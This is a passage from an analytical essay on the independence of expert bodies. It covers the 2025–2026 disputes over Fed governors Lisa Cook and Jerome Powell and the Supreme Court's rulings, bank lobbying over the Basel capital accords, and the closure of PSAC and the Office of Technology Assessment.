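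The Federal Reserve is better protected by law. Its seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president may remove one only "for cause", a phrase that the Federal Reserve Act does not define. The governors vote on interest rates together with presidents of the regional reserve banks, which commercial banks own. The Fed also sets its own budget, so Congress cannot punish it by withholding money.

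Donald Trump spent 2025 demanding much lower interest rates. In April he attacked the Fed's chairman, Jerome Powell, so fiercely that investors feared he would fire him. American share prices fell by more than 2% in a day, and the dollar also fell. The next day Trump said he had no intention of firing Powell.

Trump then tried to remove Lisa Cook, an economist whom President Biden had appointed as a Fed governor. On 20 August 2025 the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, William Pulte, published a letter accusing her of mortgage fraud. Trump called for her resignation less than 30 minutes later and announced her dismissal on 25 August. No president had previously tried to fire a governor in the Fed's 111-year history.

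Cook is accused of claiming two homes as her principal residence in 2021, before she joined the Fed, to get better loan terms. According to Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026), her lawyers reply that the Michigan house was her main home and that she described the Georgia apartment as a vacation home. No court has yet examined the mortgage documents. Cook sued, and a district judge ruled in September 2025 that she could stay in office during the case.

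In January 2026 Powell revealed that the Justice Department was criminally investigating his testimony to Congress about the cost of renovating the Fed's headquarters. He called the investigation a pretext for pressuring the Fed over interest rates. Thom Tillis, a Republican on the Senate Banking Committee, said he would oppose every nominee to the Fed until the matter was resolved. His vote mattered because the Republicans had a majority of only two on the committee.

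The Justice Department eventually dropped the investigation. An independent watchdog found no wrongdoing by Powell, according to Tin Tức's *Thống đốc Fed Lisa Cook từ chối điều trần tại Nhà Trắng*. The case was therefore weak, and Tillis had also given the White House a practical reason to end it. Trump needed the Senate to confirm his choice for the new chairman, Kevin Warsh, a former governor who had become a critic of the Fed. Warsh took over on 22 May 2026. Powell stayed on as an ordinary governor, which kept Trump from filling his seat.

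### The Supreme Court's two rulings

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court decided two cases about the president's power to dismiss officials. One of them, *Trump v. Slaughter*, concerned Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Trump had fired her without giving any of the reasons the law required. The justices held, by 6 votes to 3, that the law was unconstitutional because officials who use executive power must answer to the president. They overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect FTC commissioners in this way.

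Dozens of agencies have similar protections, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*. The reasoning extends to the labour relations and product safety boards, where Trump has also fired members, according to PBS's *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can keep her job for now*. Congress can still create expert agencies, but it can no longer protect the heads of most of them from a president who wants different experts. The same limit would probably apply to a new AI regulator.

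The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) made an exception for the Fed. Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote both majority opinions, traced it back to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses had also kept at a distance from the president. Five justices held that:

- the law protecting the Fed's governors is constitutional;
- courts may review a president's claim to have cause;
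- a governor must get notice of the charges and a chance to answer them before dismissal;
- a court may keep a governor in office while the case continues.

The majority denied Trump's request to remove Cook immediately because he had not given her a proper chance to respond. It did not define cause, but said it must meet a "substantial threshold", which would depend on how serious the misconduct was and how closely it related to the governor's work. Trump could still try again with a fairer procedure.

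Support for the Fed's independence was broader than the 5 to 4 vote suggests. Of the four dissenters, only Clarence Thomas argued that the Constitution forbids that independence. Samuel Alito, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett objected mainly that the majority had decided too much at an early stage. The government's lawyers had conceded that the law was constitutional and that independence mattered.

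The ruling relied less on the economists' argument than on the history of the two early banks. The argument appears most clearly in Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's concurring opinion. She quoted a brief from former Treasury secretaries and others, who said that politicians have an incentive to put short-term growth ahead of stable prices, which is the reasoning behind the inflation bias. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who voted against protection for the FTC on the same day, warned that even temporary doubt about the Fed's status could cause "turmoil in the U.S. and world economies".

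The historical argument may not be secure. Lev Menand, a law professor at Columbia University, points out that the early institutions were banks, whereas much of the Fed's work is regulating banks, according to the National Law Review. Barrett saw a "serious tension" between the two decisions. The majority itself said in a footnote that Congress might not be able to give the Fed regulatory powers only loosely connected with monetary policy. For now, the Fed is the only exception to the rule in *Slaughter*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

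### Who defended the Fed

The courts did the most to keep Cook in office, and they could do so only because Congress had written a "for cause" requirement for removal into statute. Tillis used the Senate's power over appointments. Most other Republican senators were more cautious, so one determined member of the president's party made a large difference.

Economists and former officials acted together, much as Haas's theory would predict. In January 2026 every living former Fed chair signed a statement condemning the investigation of Powell, and the heads of the European Central Bank, the Bank of England and other central banks declared solidarity with him. The statements strengthened the case for independence but could not have forced the administration to change course.

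Investors had more power but used it unevenly. They probably helped protect Powell in April 2025, when share prices fell immediately. They reacted much less to Cook's dismissal and the investigation of Powell, perhaps because they expected the courts or the Senate to intervene. If so, the defenders were relying on one another, and calm markets could have led the White House to think it could go further.

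The Fed case gives Posen's theory some support. Jamie Dimon, who runs JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, warned in January 2026 that weakening the Fed's independence would probably raise both inflation expectations and interest rates. Yet Cook and Powell got the most help from judges and a senator, who were not simply acting for the banks. The financial sector may have helped mainly indirectly, because judges and politicians knew that an attack on the Fed could cause a financial crisis, a concern that did not protect the FTC.

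### Cook's case after the ruling

Within weeks, Trump tried again to remove Cook. In August 2026 the White House wrote to her that Trump was considering dismissing her and invited her to respond, according to CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes*. On 7 October he appointed a committee to hear the evidence and advise whether there was cause to remove her. All three members work for his administration. One, Kevin Hassett, is his chief economic adviser and had already commented publicly on Cook.

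The committee moved its hearing from 5 November to 14 December. On 16 November Cook's lawyer, Abbe Lowell, told the White House that Cook would not attend unless it changed the procedure. He objected to Hassett's membership of the committee and to a rule requiring Cook to hand over her documents immediately but letting her see the government's evidence only seven days before the hearing. The White House has said it may proceed without her, and the committee has reserved the right to hold her absence against her, as the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve’s Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports.

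If Trump dismisses Cook again, she can return to court. The judges would then have to decide whether a disputed mortgage application from before she took office is cause for removal, a question the Supreme Court avoided in June.

Cook has continued to vote against the president's wishes. On 28 October she and one other official wanted to raise interest rates immediately, while the other ten voted to leave them unchanged, according to the German investors' article *Fed-Gouverneurin Lisa Cook* (2026). On 20 November she called for further increases. The article also cites an estimate by the investment bank TD Cowen that Trump has about a 25% chance of removing her.

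## Bank regulators and the Basel capital rules

The Basel accords are international standards for how much capital banks must have to absorb losses. A committee of central bankers and bank supervisors writes them in closed meetings in Basel, Switzerland, and national authorities turn them into regulations or laws. Many committee members work for the central banks that set interest rates. Their independence protects them from politicians who want cheaper credit, but the capital rules bring them into conflict with the banks. The banks know their own business better than any supervisor and can save billions of dollars if the requirements fall.

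### What bank capital does

A bank funds its loans partly with deposits and other borrowing, which it must repay, and partly with capital, which is mostly shareholders' money and past profits it has kept. The bank lends out its capital too, rather than setting it aside as cash. Losses reduce capital first, so a bank that has lent $100 million and has $8 million of capital can lose up to $8 million and still repay everything it borrowed.

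Shareholders usually prefer less capital because it raises their return. If the loans earn a profit of $1 million a year, the return is 12.5% on $8 million of capital but about 36% on $2.8 million, ignoring the interest on the extra borrowing. A bank that expects the government to rescue it has even more reason to keep its capital low, because taxpayers would bear some of its losses.

### The Basel Committee and the 1988 accord

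Central bankers set up the Basel Committee in 1974, after bank failures in Germany and New York caused losses abroad. Lall (2009), in *Why Basel II Failed and Why Any Basel III is Doomed*, reports that the committee met four times a year and published no record of who attended or what they discussed. Its 14 subcommittees did much of the technical work and often consulted bankers informally.

The first capital accord, Basel I, followed the Latin American debt crisis of 1982. Congress pressed American regulators to make banks hold more capital, and the banks complained that Japanese competitors could operate with much less. According to *Between power and purpose* (Kapstein 1992), central bankers all feared that a panic at one international bank could spread around the world, but at first they had no common plan for preventing it.

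The United States and Britain settled the matter by announcing their own common standard in January 1987. International banks needed to do business in New York and London, so other governments had reason to fear that the two countries would impose the standard on foreign banks. Japan joined later that year, and the Committee published the accord in July 1988. Japanese banks won a concession that let them count part of the unrealized gains on their shareholdings as capital.

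Kapstein concluded that the agreement came from American and British political power combined with the two governments' shared purpose. He did not claim that the central bankers were an epistemic community, and Haas called them only "epistemic-like". Zieliński's *Central bankers as epistemic community* reports the opposite view, that central bankers have all four traits in Haas's definition. Both views may be right about different periods, because officials who disagreed in the early 1980s had worked together for many years by the time they wrote the second accord.

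The accord had no enforcement mechanism, but more than 100 countries had adopted it by the late 1990s, according to Quillin's study of the negotiations. It required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their assets, with each asset weighted by its risk. Bonds issued by rich governments had a weight of 0% and ordinary company loans a weight of 100%. A bank therefore needed $8 million of capital for a $100 million company loan, whether the borrower was a secure multinational or close to bankruptcy.

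Banks soon took advantage of these crude categories. They lent to riskier borrowers within each category, who paid more interest, and sold loans to investors as securities while often keeping much of the risk. Capital levels rose when the accord took effect but were falling again by the late 1990s.

### How large banks won the use of their own models

In 1998 the Committee began to write a replacement, Basel II, which it published in 2004. The main change was to let large banks use their own models of how risky their borrowers were. Each bank put its estimates, most importantly the probability that a borrower would default, into a formula set by the Committee. In the Committee's illustrations, a company loan with a 1% chance of default each year had a weight of about 92%, and one with a 0.1% chance had a weight of about 30%.

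If a bank's model gives the $100 million loan a weight of 35%, the bank needs only $2.8 million of capital instead of $8 million. With the original $8 million, it could make about $286 million of such loans. The lower requirement is reasonable if the borrower is that safe. But the bank profits from a low estimate of the risk, and data from good years will understate the losses in a crisis, when many borrowers default together.

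Lall's account centres on the Institute of International Finance (IIF), which represented large American and European banks and had been lobbying for internal models since November 1997. Regulators were doubtful at first, and Bank of England staff said in 1998 that there were "significant hurdles". The Committee's first proposal, in June 1999, contained a few paragraphs on the idea. The IIF formed a committee on Basel II that month, and its working groups then helped the Basel subcommittees draft parts of the accord. By January 2001 the second proposal included a full method based on banks' own ratings.

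Smaller banks learned what this meant for them only when they read the second proposal. "We didn't get involved until quite a late stage," an official of an American community bankers' association told Lall. Five large emerging economies, none of which had a seat on the Committee, objected in 2002, and its chairman, William McDonough, accused them of trying to "derail the whole process".

The public played almost no part. Green European Journal reports that the Committee received 443 comment letters in two rounds of consultation. About 70% came from private financial firms, 15% from supervisors, and only a handful from civil society groups.

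The Committee had promised to maintain the overall level of capital. But one of its studies forecast that requirements would fall by 7.1% to 26.7% for banks using the most advanced method, while rising by 1.7% for banks using the standard weights. For banks using their own ratings, the weight on the highest-rated securities backed by loans fell from a proposed 20% to 7%. That reduced the capital required for $100 million of these securities from $1.6 million to $560,000.

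### Whether the banks captured the Committee

Lall calls this regulatory capture and attributes it to timing and information more than to money. The large banks knew the Committee's plans first, and each early decision made the next one harder to reverse. He argues that being first matters this much only when no legislature has to ratify the result. Groups that arrive late to a treaty negotiation can still ask their parliament to reject the treaty, but the banks' late-arriving opponents had no such opportunity.

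Lall's evidence of influence is stronger than his evidence that Basel II helped cause the financial crisis of 2007–2009. American banks were still following the older rules when the crisis began, though he argues that they were already preparing for the new ones. His most striking example is Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender. When it adopted the advanced method in June 2007, its risk-weighted assets almost halved, and its chief executive said the surplus capital allowed it to raise its dividend. When it collapsed a few months later, its capital was just 2% of its total assets. But the collapse began when Northern Rock could no longer borrow in the money markets, a risk for which Basel II set no minimum standard. The example shows how much capital a model could free up, but not that Basel II caused the failure.

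Kevin Young's *Transnational regulatory capture* (2012) used archives and interviews to examine the same lobbying. He found that banks had unprecedented access to the Committee but often failed to get what they wanted, and that some of the influence they did have made the rules stricter. His earlier thesis, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (2010), compared campaigns in five countries and found that success depended on a fragile combination of conditions. Conflict between businesses strongly affected the outcome.

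The two accounts differ partly because Lall concentrated on internal ratings, trading risk, market risk models and securities made from loans, four subjects on which the industry prevailed. A study of those four could easily overstate how often lobbying worked. The Committee refused the IIF's request to let banks set capital entirely with their own credit models, and despite opposition from many banks, it added a charge for operational risks such as fraud and computer failure.

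Later research also supports both sides. Commain (2022) examined 29 issues in the next accord, Basel III, and found that banks' lobbying succeeded only when the context favoured it. But *Bank Lobbying* (Igan and Lambert, 2019) reviewed the broader evidence and found it consistent with capture. On Basel II, the banks lost many arguments but won one of the most valuable to them, and a count of wins and losses would not show how much each mattered to them.

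### Careers and shared training

Regulators and bankers often knew each other. Peter Cooke of the Bank of England, who led the Committee when it wrote Basel I, had helped found the IIF, according to Lall. McDonough had worked for 22 years at the First National Bank of Chicago before he became a regulator, and he joined the investment bank Merrill Lynch in 2006. These careers explain the banks' easy access, but they don't show that either man made a decision to please a past or future employer.

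*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), by David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, tracked American bank regulators through online career histories and found that more of them left for private jobs when enforcement was strict. This suggests that banks want people who understand demanding rules, and that they do not mainly hire regulators to reward leniency. A regulator may therefore improve his or her job prospects by being tough, but still has a reason to prefer complicated rules that only specialists understand.

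Shared training can lead supervisors and bankers to agree even when no job offer is involved. Many supervisors and bank risk managers had studied the same financial economics and thought a good measure of risk should be precise, based on data and sensitive to differences between borrowers. By those standards a bank's model looked better than the crude categories of Basel I, so a supervisor could sincerely agree with the IIF without being pressured. Both groups might then fail to raise doubts they had not learned to raise, such as whether the past was a good guide to a crisis.

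The Committee's treatment of value-at-risk models is a good test of this. These models estimate a loss that a bank should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. In 1995 the Committee accepted banks' own models after the IIF objected to the Committee's planned standard method. During the turmoil over Russian bonds in 1998, Bankers Trust's losses exceeded its model's estimate on five days in one quarter, when fewer than one was expected. Lall found that nobody on the Committee questioned the continued use of the models in 1999.

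Judged by Haas's test of anomalous evidence, the supervisors behaved as captured regulators would, though experts merely attached to their methods might have done the same. A former member of the Committee told Lall that the industry had convinced it to require less capital for trading, and added, "In good times, it's hard to go against the banks." The Committee tightened those requirements in 2009, after the losses had become impossible to ignore.

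### The tightening after 2008

The bank rescues of 2008 made bank capital, until then an obscure subject, important to voters. No mass movement demanded higher capital ratios, but heads of government had to explain why taxpayers had paid for bankers' mistakes. The Basel Committee admitted China, India and other emerging economies in 2009. The Group of 20 (G20), a forum of the largest economies, led the effort to strengthen the standards, and its leaders endorsed Basel III in November 2010 (Porter 2011), the year before the Occupy Wall Street protests began.

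Basel II required common equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses most reliably, equal to 2% of risk-weighted assets. Basel III raised this to 7%, including a buffer that a bank can use only if it limits its dividends and bonuses. For a $100 million loan with a 100% weight, the required equity rose from $2 million to $7 million. The largest international banks had to hold more. Basel III also introduced liquidity standards and a leverage ratio, which ignores the risk weights. Jeric notes in *Managing risks, preventing crises* that countries applied these voluntary standards very differently.

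Public anger forced the supervisors to raise capital requirements, but they still chose the amount. The IIF forecast in 2010 that the reforms would leave output in the main rich economies about 3% lower after five years. The Committee kept the increase but gave banks until 2019 to comply in full. A group of 20 finance professors told the *Financial Times* that equity should fund at least 15% of a bank's total assets, but Basel III's leverage ratio was only 3%.

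Congress wrote part of the reform into law. An amendment by Senator Susan Collins to the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 prevented large American banks from using their models to go below the capital requirements that applied to banks generally. The Basel Committee followed with a weaker limit in December 2017, when it agreed on the last part of Basel III. Under that limit, a bank's models can't reduce its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the figure under the standard weights. A bank that held only loans like the one in the example would need $5.8 million of capital for each $100 million, even if its model still calculated $2.8 million.

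### The American Basel III endgame

Bankers called the adoption of this last part the "Basel III endgame". In the United States, the Fed and two other agencies were responsible for it, and they published a plan in July 2023. Bank safety was again in the news because Silicon Valley Bank had failed in March, after depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led the work. The plan would have raised capital requirements by 16% overall for the banks it covered, and by nearly 20% for the largest.

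The banks responded with a campaign that The MortgagePoint's *Banking Regulators Release Reform Package to Overhaul Capital Requirements* (2026) calls "extraordinary". They bought television advertisements, some during football games, warning that the plan would make borrowing more expensive for families and small businesses, and they threatened to sue. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that they persuaded Republicans and dozens of Democrats in Congress to press the Fed to reconsider.

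The banks had useful allies. Civil rights and housing groups objected to higher weights on mortgages with small down payments, and renewable energy developers feared losing bank investment in their projects. The plan also gave medium-sized banks a reason to side with the largest ones, because it would have applied the new method to every bank with at least $100 billion in assets, according to Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026). Young had found that disputes between businesses affected their success, and this plan largely united the large and medium-sized banks against it.

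Culpepper's theory of quiet politics suggests that business does best when voters are not paying attention, yet here the banks paid to attract it. They could do so safely because few organized groups defended higher capital requirements. Borrowers can easily imagine a more expensive loan, but the benefit of more capital is a lower risk of a crisis that may never happen anyway.

In March 2024 the Fed's chairman, Jerome Powell, told Congress to expect "broad and material changes". That September Barr outlined a revised plan that would raise capital requirements for the largest banks by 9%. The agencies had not formally issued it when Donald Trump won the presidential election in November. Barr gave up the vice chair's post early in 2025 but remained a governor. He said he wanted to avoid a legal fight with Trump, who was reportedly planning to demote him.

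His successor, Michelle Bowman, had worked at her family's bank in Kansas and voted against the 2023 plan. In March 2026 the agencies issued her proposals, which would reduce requirements for banks of every size, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026). The smaller banks, which had lost out under Basel II, would get the largest percentage reduction. Barr cast the Fed board's only vote against the proposals.

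| Stage | Change in required capital |
|---|---|
| Basel I, 1988 | First common minimum, 8% of risk-weighted assets |
| Basel II, 2004 | Minimum still 8%, but forecast cuts of 7.1–26.7% for banks using the most advanced method |
| Basel III, 2010 | Common equity up from 2% to 7% of risk-weighted assets |
| American proposal, July 2023 | Up 16% overall, and nearly 20% for the largest banks |
| Revised American plan, September 2024 | Up 9% for the largest banks |
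| American proposals, March 2026 | Down 4.8% for the largest banks, 5.2% for other large banks and 7.8% for smaller ones |

For a very large bank that must have $100 billion of capital, the requirement would have risen to almost $120 billion under the first American plan and $109 billion under the second. Under the third, it would fall to about $95 billion. The election cannot explain the whole drop, because more than $10 billion of it came while President Biden's appointees were still in charge. The election probably explains why the planned increase then became a reduction.

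The banks' success doesn't prove that the original plan was right. The Basel Committee had said that the final part of Basel III should not significantly increase overall capital requirements, and the American plan was stricter than the international standard in several places. Bowman also argued that excessive requirements on low-risk lending have unintended effects. Barr replied that her plan would make the financial system riskier. *The Power of Delay* (2021) argues for another explanation, that a government whose economy depends on banks for credit will protect them even without lobbying. That describes much of Europe better than the United States, where companies raise more of their money by selling shares and bonds.

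Some of the post-crisis reform has survived. The 2026 proposals would keep most of the Basel III increase and replace the largest banks' own credit models with standard weights. The Collins amendment had already removed much of the models' value to American banks. Bowman also refused part of the industry's request on the surcharge for the largest banks, telling Congress in June that the industry's preferred method would have lowered capital to levels that made some people uncomfortable.

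The Fed had still not adopted the rules at the start of December 2026. On 30 September, it had finalized a related change to its stress tests, meant to make capital requirements less volatile (Federal Reserve, 2026). Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026) reports that Bowman expected to finish the capital rules by the end of the year, and that bankers no longer expected major changes. The advocacy group Better Markets has sued, accusing Bowman of meeting secretly with the heads of large banks to shape the rules. Perera's *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature* (2026) reports the Fed's reply that the lawsuit is premature while the rules are pending.

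The banks now worry that a later majority at the agencies could raise the requirements again. Six industry executives told Asharq Al-Awsat in October that they hoped Bowman would win Democratic support for the final rules, even though Trump had appointed four of the seven governors. Most would rather have a quick bipartisan vote than hold out for further reductions. Lisa Cook and Philip Jefferson, both Biden appointees, voted for the March proposals but said they would judge the final version on its merits.

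## The abolition of two science advice bodies in Washington

American bank supervisors lost their argument over capital requirements after 2023, but their agencies survived. By contrast, politicians in Washington closed two science advice bodies in the late twentieth century. In 1973 President Nixon abolished the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), some of whose members had publicly opposed his policies. In 1995 Congress stopped funding its own Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which had tried hard not to take sides.

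### PSAC under Eisenhower and Kennedy

When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957, the White House's only source of independent scientific advice was a little-used committee attached to an office that had managed production during the Korean War. According to a history in the Ford Library, President Eisenhower moved the committee into the White House within a month. It became the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), and James Killian, the president of MIT, became Eisenhower's first full-time science adviser.

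PSAC's members were mostly university scientists who served part-time. Primack and von Hippel's 1974 book *Advice and Dissent* describes how the members supervised panels that drew on several hundred other scientists. The science adviser also had a full-time staff of about a dozen, which became the Office of Science and Technology in 1962. Their main job was to check government agencies' proposals, which were sometimes self-serving. A president deciding whether to build a missile would otherwise have heard mainly from the armed service that wanted it.

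Eisenhower and Kennedy both made good use of the committee. In 1958 it helped persuade Eisenhower to give the space programme to a civilian agency, NASA. In 1963 Kennedy told his departments to carry out the recommendations of a PSAC report on pesticides, which supported many of Rachel Carson's warnings in *Silent Spring*. He also overruled his advisers at times. They advised against sending people to the Moon because of the cost, according to WordDisk's encyclopedia entry *President's Science Advisory Committee*. The disagreement did not threaten the committee, whose members generally gave their advice in private.

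### Richard Garwin's testimony

The advisers' relations with the White House deteriorated during the Vietnam War, and under Nixon some of them took their disagreements to Congress. The best-known case concerned the supersonic transport (SST), an airliner that Boeing was developing mostly at the government's expense. Early in 1969 the White House asked a panel led by Richard Garwin, the IBM physicist who had written against Sentinel with Hans Bethe, to review the project. The panel advised the government to stop paying for prototypes. The White House kept the report confidential, and in September Nixon announced that he would continue the programme.

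Garwin, by then a member of PSAC, testified against the SST before Congress in 1970. He said, among other things, that the plane would make as much noise on takeoff as 50 jumbo jets taking off together. He relied on public information and did not reveal what his panel had told the president. He compared himself to a lawyer with several clients, who may advise one as long as he does not use another's secrets.

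This was a reasonable position for a part-time adviser with another job. But Nixon had reason to object, since Garwin's work for the White House had made him a more credible witness against it. Officials may also share less with advisers who expect to testify later.

Congress stopped funding the SST in March 1971, when the Senate voted against it by 51 to 46. Boeing and the aviation unions had lobbied hard for the plane. Garwin's testimony helped the opponents, but they also had public support. A Harvard physicist, William Shurcliff, had founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967, environmental groups had joined the campaign, and many legislators doubted that the plane would ever make money. The White House did not release the Garwin panel's report until August 1971, after environmentalists sued to obtain it.

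Other scientists who had advised presidents opposed Nixon on missile defence. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, and Abram Chayes edited a book against the ABM system in 1969. TIME's *Nixon v. the Scientists* reports that Nixon's own consultants publicly criticized him over the Safeguard system, the SST and the use of defoliants in Vietnam. Safeguard had survived a tied vote in the Senate and the SST lost by five votes, so a few respected witnesses could be a serious problem for a president.

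### How Nixon ended the committee

After his landslide re-election in November 1972, Nixon accepted the resignations of PSAC's members and did not replace them. He did not need a vote in Congress because Eisenhower had set up the committee on his own authority.

The Office of Science and Technology had a stronger legal basis. Kennedy had created it through a reorganization plan, which let presidents rearrange executive agencies with the force of law. Nixon used the same procedure to abolish it. He submitted his plan in January 1973, and it would take effect unless the House or the Senate voted it down within 60 days. Neither did, and the office closed at the start of July. Haas expected inertia to protect expert institutions, but here Congress's inaction let Nixon abolish one.

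Nixon's stated aim was to save money and streamline the White House. *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1973* (U.S. Statutes at Large, 1973) did extend beyond science, also abolishing the Office of Emergency Preparedness and the Civil Defense Advisory Council. But a part-time committee cost little, and the people involved saw other motives. In his memoir *In War and Peace*, Stever (2002) recalls a White House "determined to get rid of its entire science apparatus". A policy paper from the Ford administration, also in the Ford Library, complains that the science office had become a "special pleader" for scientists and often the president's critic. Public dissent was therefore probably the main reason, and the wider reorganization gave Nixon a convenient opportunity.

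Guyford Stever took over as science adviser while still directing the National Science Foundation, one of the agencies whose proposals an independent adviser was supposed to check. He had no responsibility for military questions.

On 29 August 1974, less than three weeks after Ford succeeded Nixon as president, the National Academy of Sciences wrote to ask Ford's counsel to discuss how the president could again get competent scientific advice (Ford Library, 1974). Ford was receptive, and in May 1976 Congress passed a law that created the Office of Science and Technology Policy in the White House, with a director whom the Senate must confirm.

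The office has lasted, but the President's Committee on Science and Technology, set up by the same law, was soon abolished. A reorganization plan ended it in 1977, under President Carter, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *Establishment of Committee*. George H. W. Bush created another committee of outside advisers by executive order in 1990, and later presidents have issued their own orders and chosen their own members. Congress could guarantee the president a science office, but it could not make him consult independent scientists. The statute protects the office better than it would have in 1973, because Congress let the president's reorganization power lapse in 1984.

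### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

Congress had begun planning its own advisory office before Nixon closed his. Work on the supersonic transport, missile defence and the space programme had shown legislators how much they depended on the agencies that wanted the money. "We in the Congress are constantly outmanned and outgunned," said Charles Mosher, a Republican who helped to write the bill. Kunkle (1995) concludes in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* that this wish for independent advice was the most important reason for creating the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Some business leaders feared that technology assessment would become "technology arrestment", so the bill's supporters promised that the office would supply information and not regulate or make policy. The House passed the bill by 256 votes to 118, and Nixon signed it in October 1972.

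A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw OTA and appointed its director. Committee chairs could request a study for themselves or on behalf of the senior minority member or a majority of the committee. The board could also request one, and the director could propose one after consulting the board. Ordinary members could not request studies. The first study settled a practical dispute about generic drugs. Senator Edward Kennedy's health subcommittee had heard drug manufacturers and government experts contradict each other, so he asked OTA to find out who was right.

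For each assessment, OTA's staff worked with contractors and a panel of outside experts and interested groups, and sent the draft to reviewers. The finished report set out several policies and their likely consequences but did not recommend one. A full study usually took 18 months to two years. *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* (Leary, 1995) reports that both sides in a floor debate often quoted the same OTA report.

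Congress capped OTA's permanent staff at 143 for most of the agency's last decade, and contractors brought the total to about 190. OTA cost about $22 million in its last full year and produced around 50 publications a year, according to the American Institute of Physics's *On the Edge* (1995). The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* puts the agency's lifetime output at about 750 publications, including background papers and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments.

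### Neutrality and the missile defence reports

OTA nearly failed in its first years. Conservatives suspected it of working for Kennedy, its first chairman. Its second director, Russell Peterson, drew up his own list of subjects to study, hoping to influence policy, and lasted barely a year. John Gibbons, a physicist, took over in 1979, went back to answering the committees' questions, and kept the job for 14 years.

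In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, the political scientist Bruce Bimber explains why this worked. A president's advisers serve one politician, who can reward loyalty and punish dissent, while experts in Congress serve many committees and two parties, any of which may control their budget after the next election. If they help one side, they alienate people whose support they'll need later. Bimber argues that OTA's neutrality was a strategy for survival, and that the structure of Congress encouraged it. The same reasoning explains why Garwin's independence was so dangerous to PSAC, which advised the president.

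Neutrality was hardest to maintain on missile defence. In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, or Star Wars, to protect the country from Soviet missiles. The next year OTA published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, who later worked on the Nunn–Lugar programme. He concluded that a near-perfect defence was too unlikely to base policy on. The administration accused OTA of revealing secrets, and government weapons experts disputed Carter's technical claims. Gibbons sent the paper to three reviewers, who praised it and advised him not to withdraw it. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, replied that all three were unsympathetic to missile defence.

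Kunkle writes that OTA overcame the charges about secrets and afterwards mostly avoided contentious subjects. But it published two more large studies of missile defence, and the 1988 study warned that the system's software might fail catastrophically when first used in a war. That year Senator Jesse Helms, who later brought down the arms control agency, called OTA's work on the subject "pernicious and distorted". OTA had a rule against recommending policies, but if the technology would not work, a careful report about it was bound to help the president's opponents.

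### The votes of 1995

Republicans won control of both chambers of Congress in the 1994 elections, for the first time in forty years. They had promised a smaller government, and Senator Connie Mack, who chaired the subcommittee on Congress's own budget, proposed closing OTA. Mack and his allies said that other organizations could do its work. Robert Walker, the new chairman of the House Science Committee, complained that OTA's reports often arrived after Congress had made its decision.

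Amo Houghton, a Republican from New York, proposed a compromise to move OTA into the Congressional Research Service with a budget of $15 million. On 21 June the House voted 228 to 201 to consider his version, then rejected it 213 to 214. Democrats protested that the Republican leaders had ignored two members still trying to vote. The leaders set the result aside, and the next day the House approved the money 220 to 204, as AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995) recounts.

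On 20 July the Senate rejected a similar plan by 54 votes to 45. Negotiators from the two chambers then had to choose between the House and Senate versions. AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995) warned that OTA could easily disappear from a $2.2 billion bill unless the public showed "significant" support for it. No such support appeared, and the negotiators chose to close OTA. According to COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995), in a newsletter for social scientists, they accepted Democrat Harry Reid's view that OTA was "a luxury". The office closed at the end of September.

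Congress stopped funding OTA but did not repeal the law that had created it, so the agency still existed legally, with no staff or budget.

### Whether neutrality left OTA without defenders

Gibbons blamed the OTA's design, telling Leary, "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one." Will Rinehart goes further in Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019), suggesting that a less neutral OTA might have survived with one party's support. In 1995, however, that party would probably have been the Democrats, who had just lost both chambers of Congress.

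Comparing OTA with Congress's other advisers also casts doubt on the idea that neutrality was its problem. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates what bills will cost, is just as careful not to recommend policies. Yet the bill that closed OTA gave CBO $1.1 million and 13 additional positions, according to the Congressional Record (1995). Congress needs CBO's estimates to write its budget, but it could pass any law without an OTA report. The Congressional Research Service is also neutral and answers questions from every member. OTA worked mainly for committee chairs, and the Republicans who took over those posts in 1995 had little experience of it. OTA lacked a constituency mainly because few members used it directly and no procedure depended on it.

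A majority of the House voted to keep the Office of Technology Assessment, and prominent conservatives such as Senator Orrin Hatch tried to save it. But few of its defenders cared enough to hold up a large spending bill, and Senator Connie Mack, who wanted it abolished, sat on the committee that settled the matter.

The other main explanation is that the new majority wanted to make a visible cut to Congress's own budget before cutting other people's programmes. *The Death of an Agency* (Bimber 1998) calls the closure "budget symbolism" and finds that Congress chose OTA because it was small, little known and had no constituency. The amounts support this explanation. OTA's $22 million was about a ninth of the roughly $200 million that the Senate committee's bill would cut from the previous year's spending on Congress. Houghton's compromise would have saved almost a third of OTA's budget and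 kept most of its work, but it would not have let Republicans announce that they had abolished an agency.

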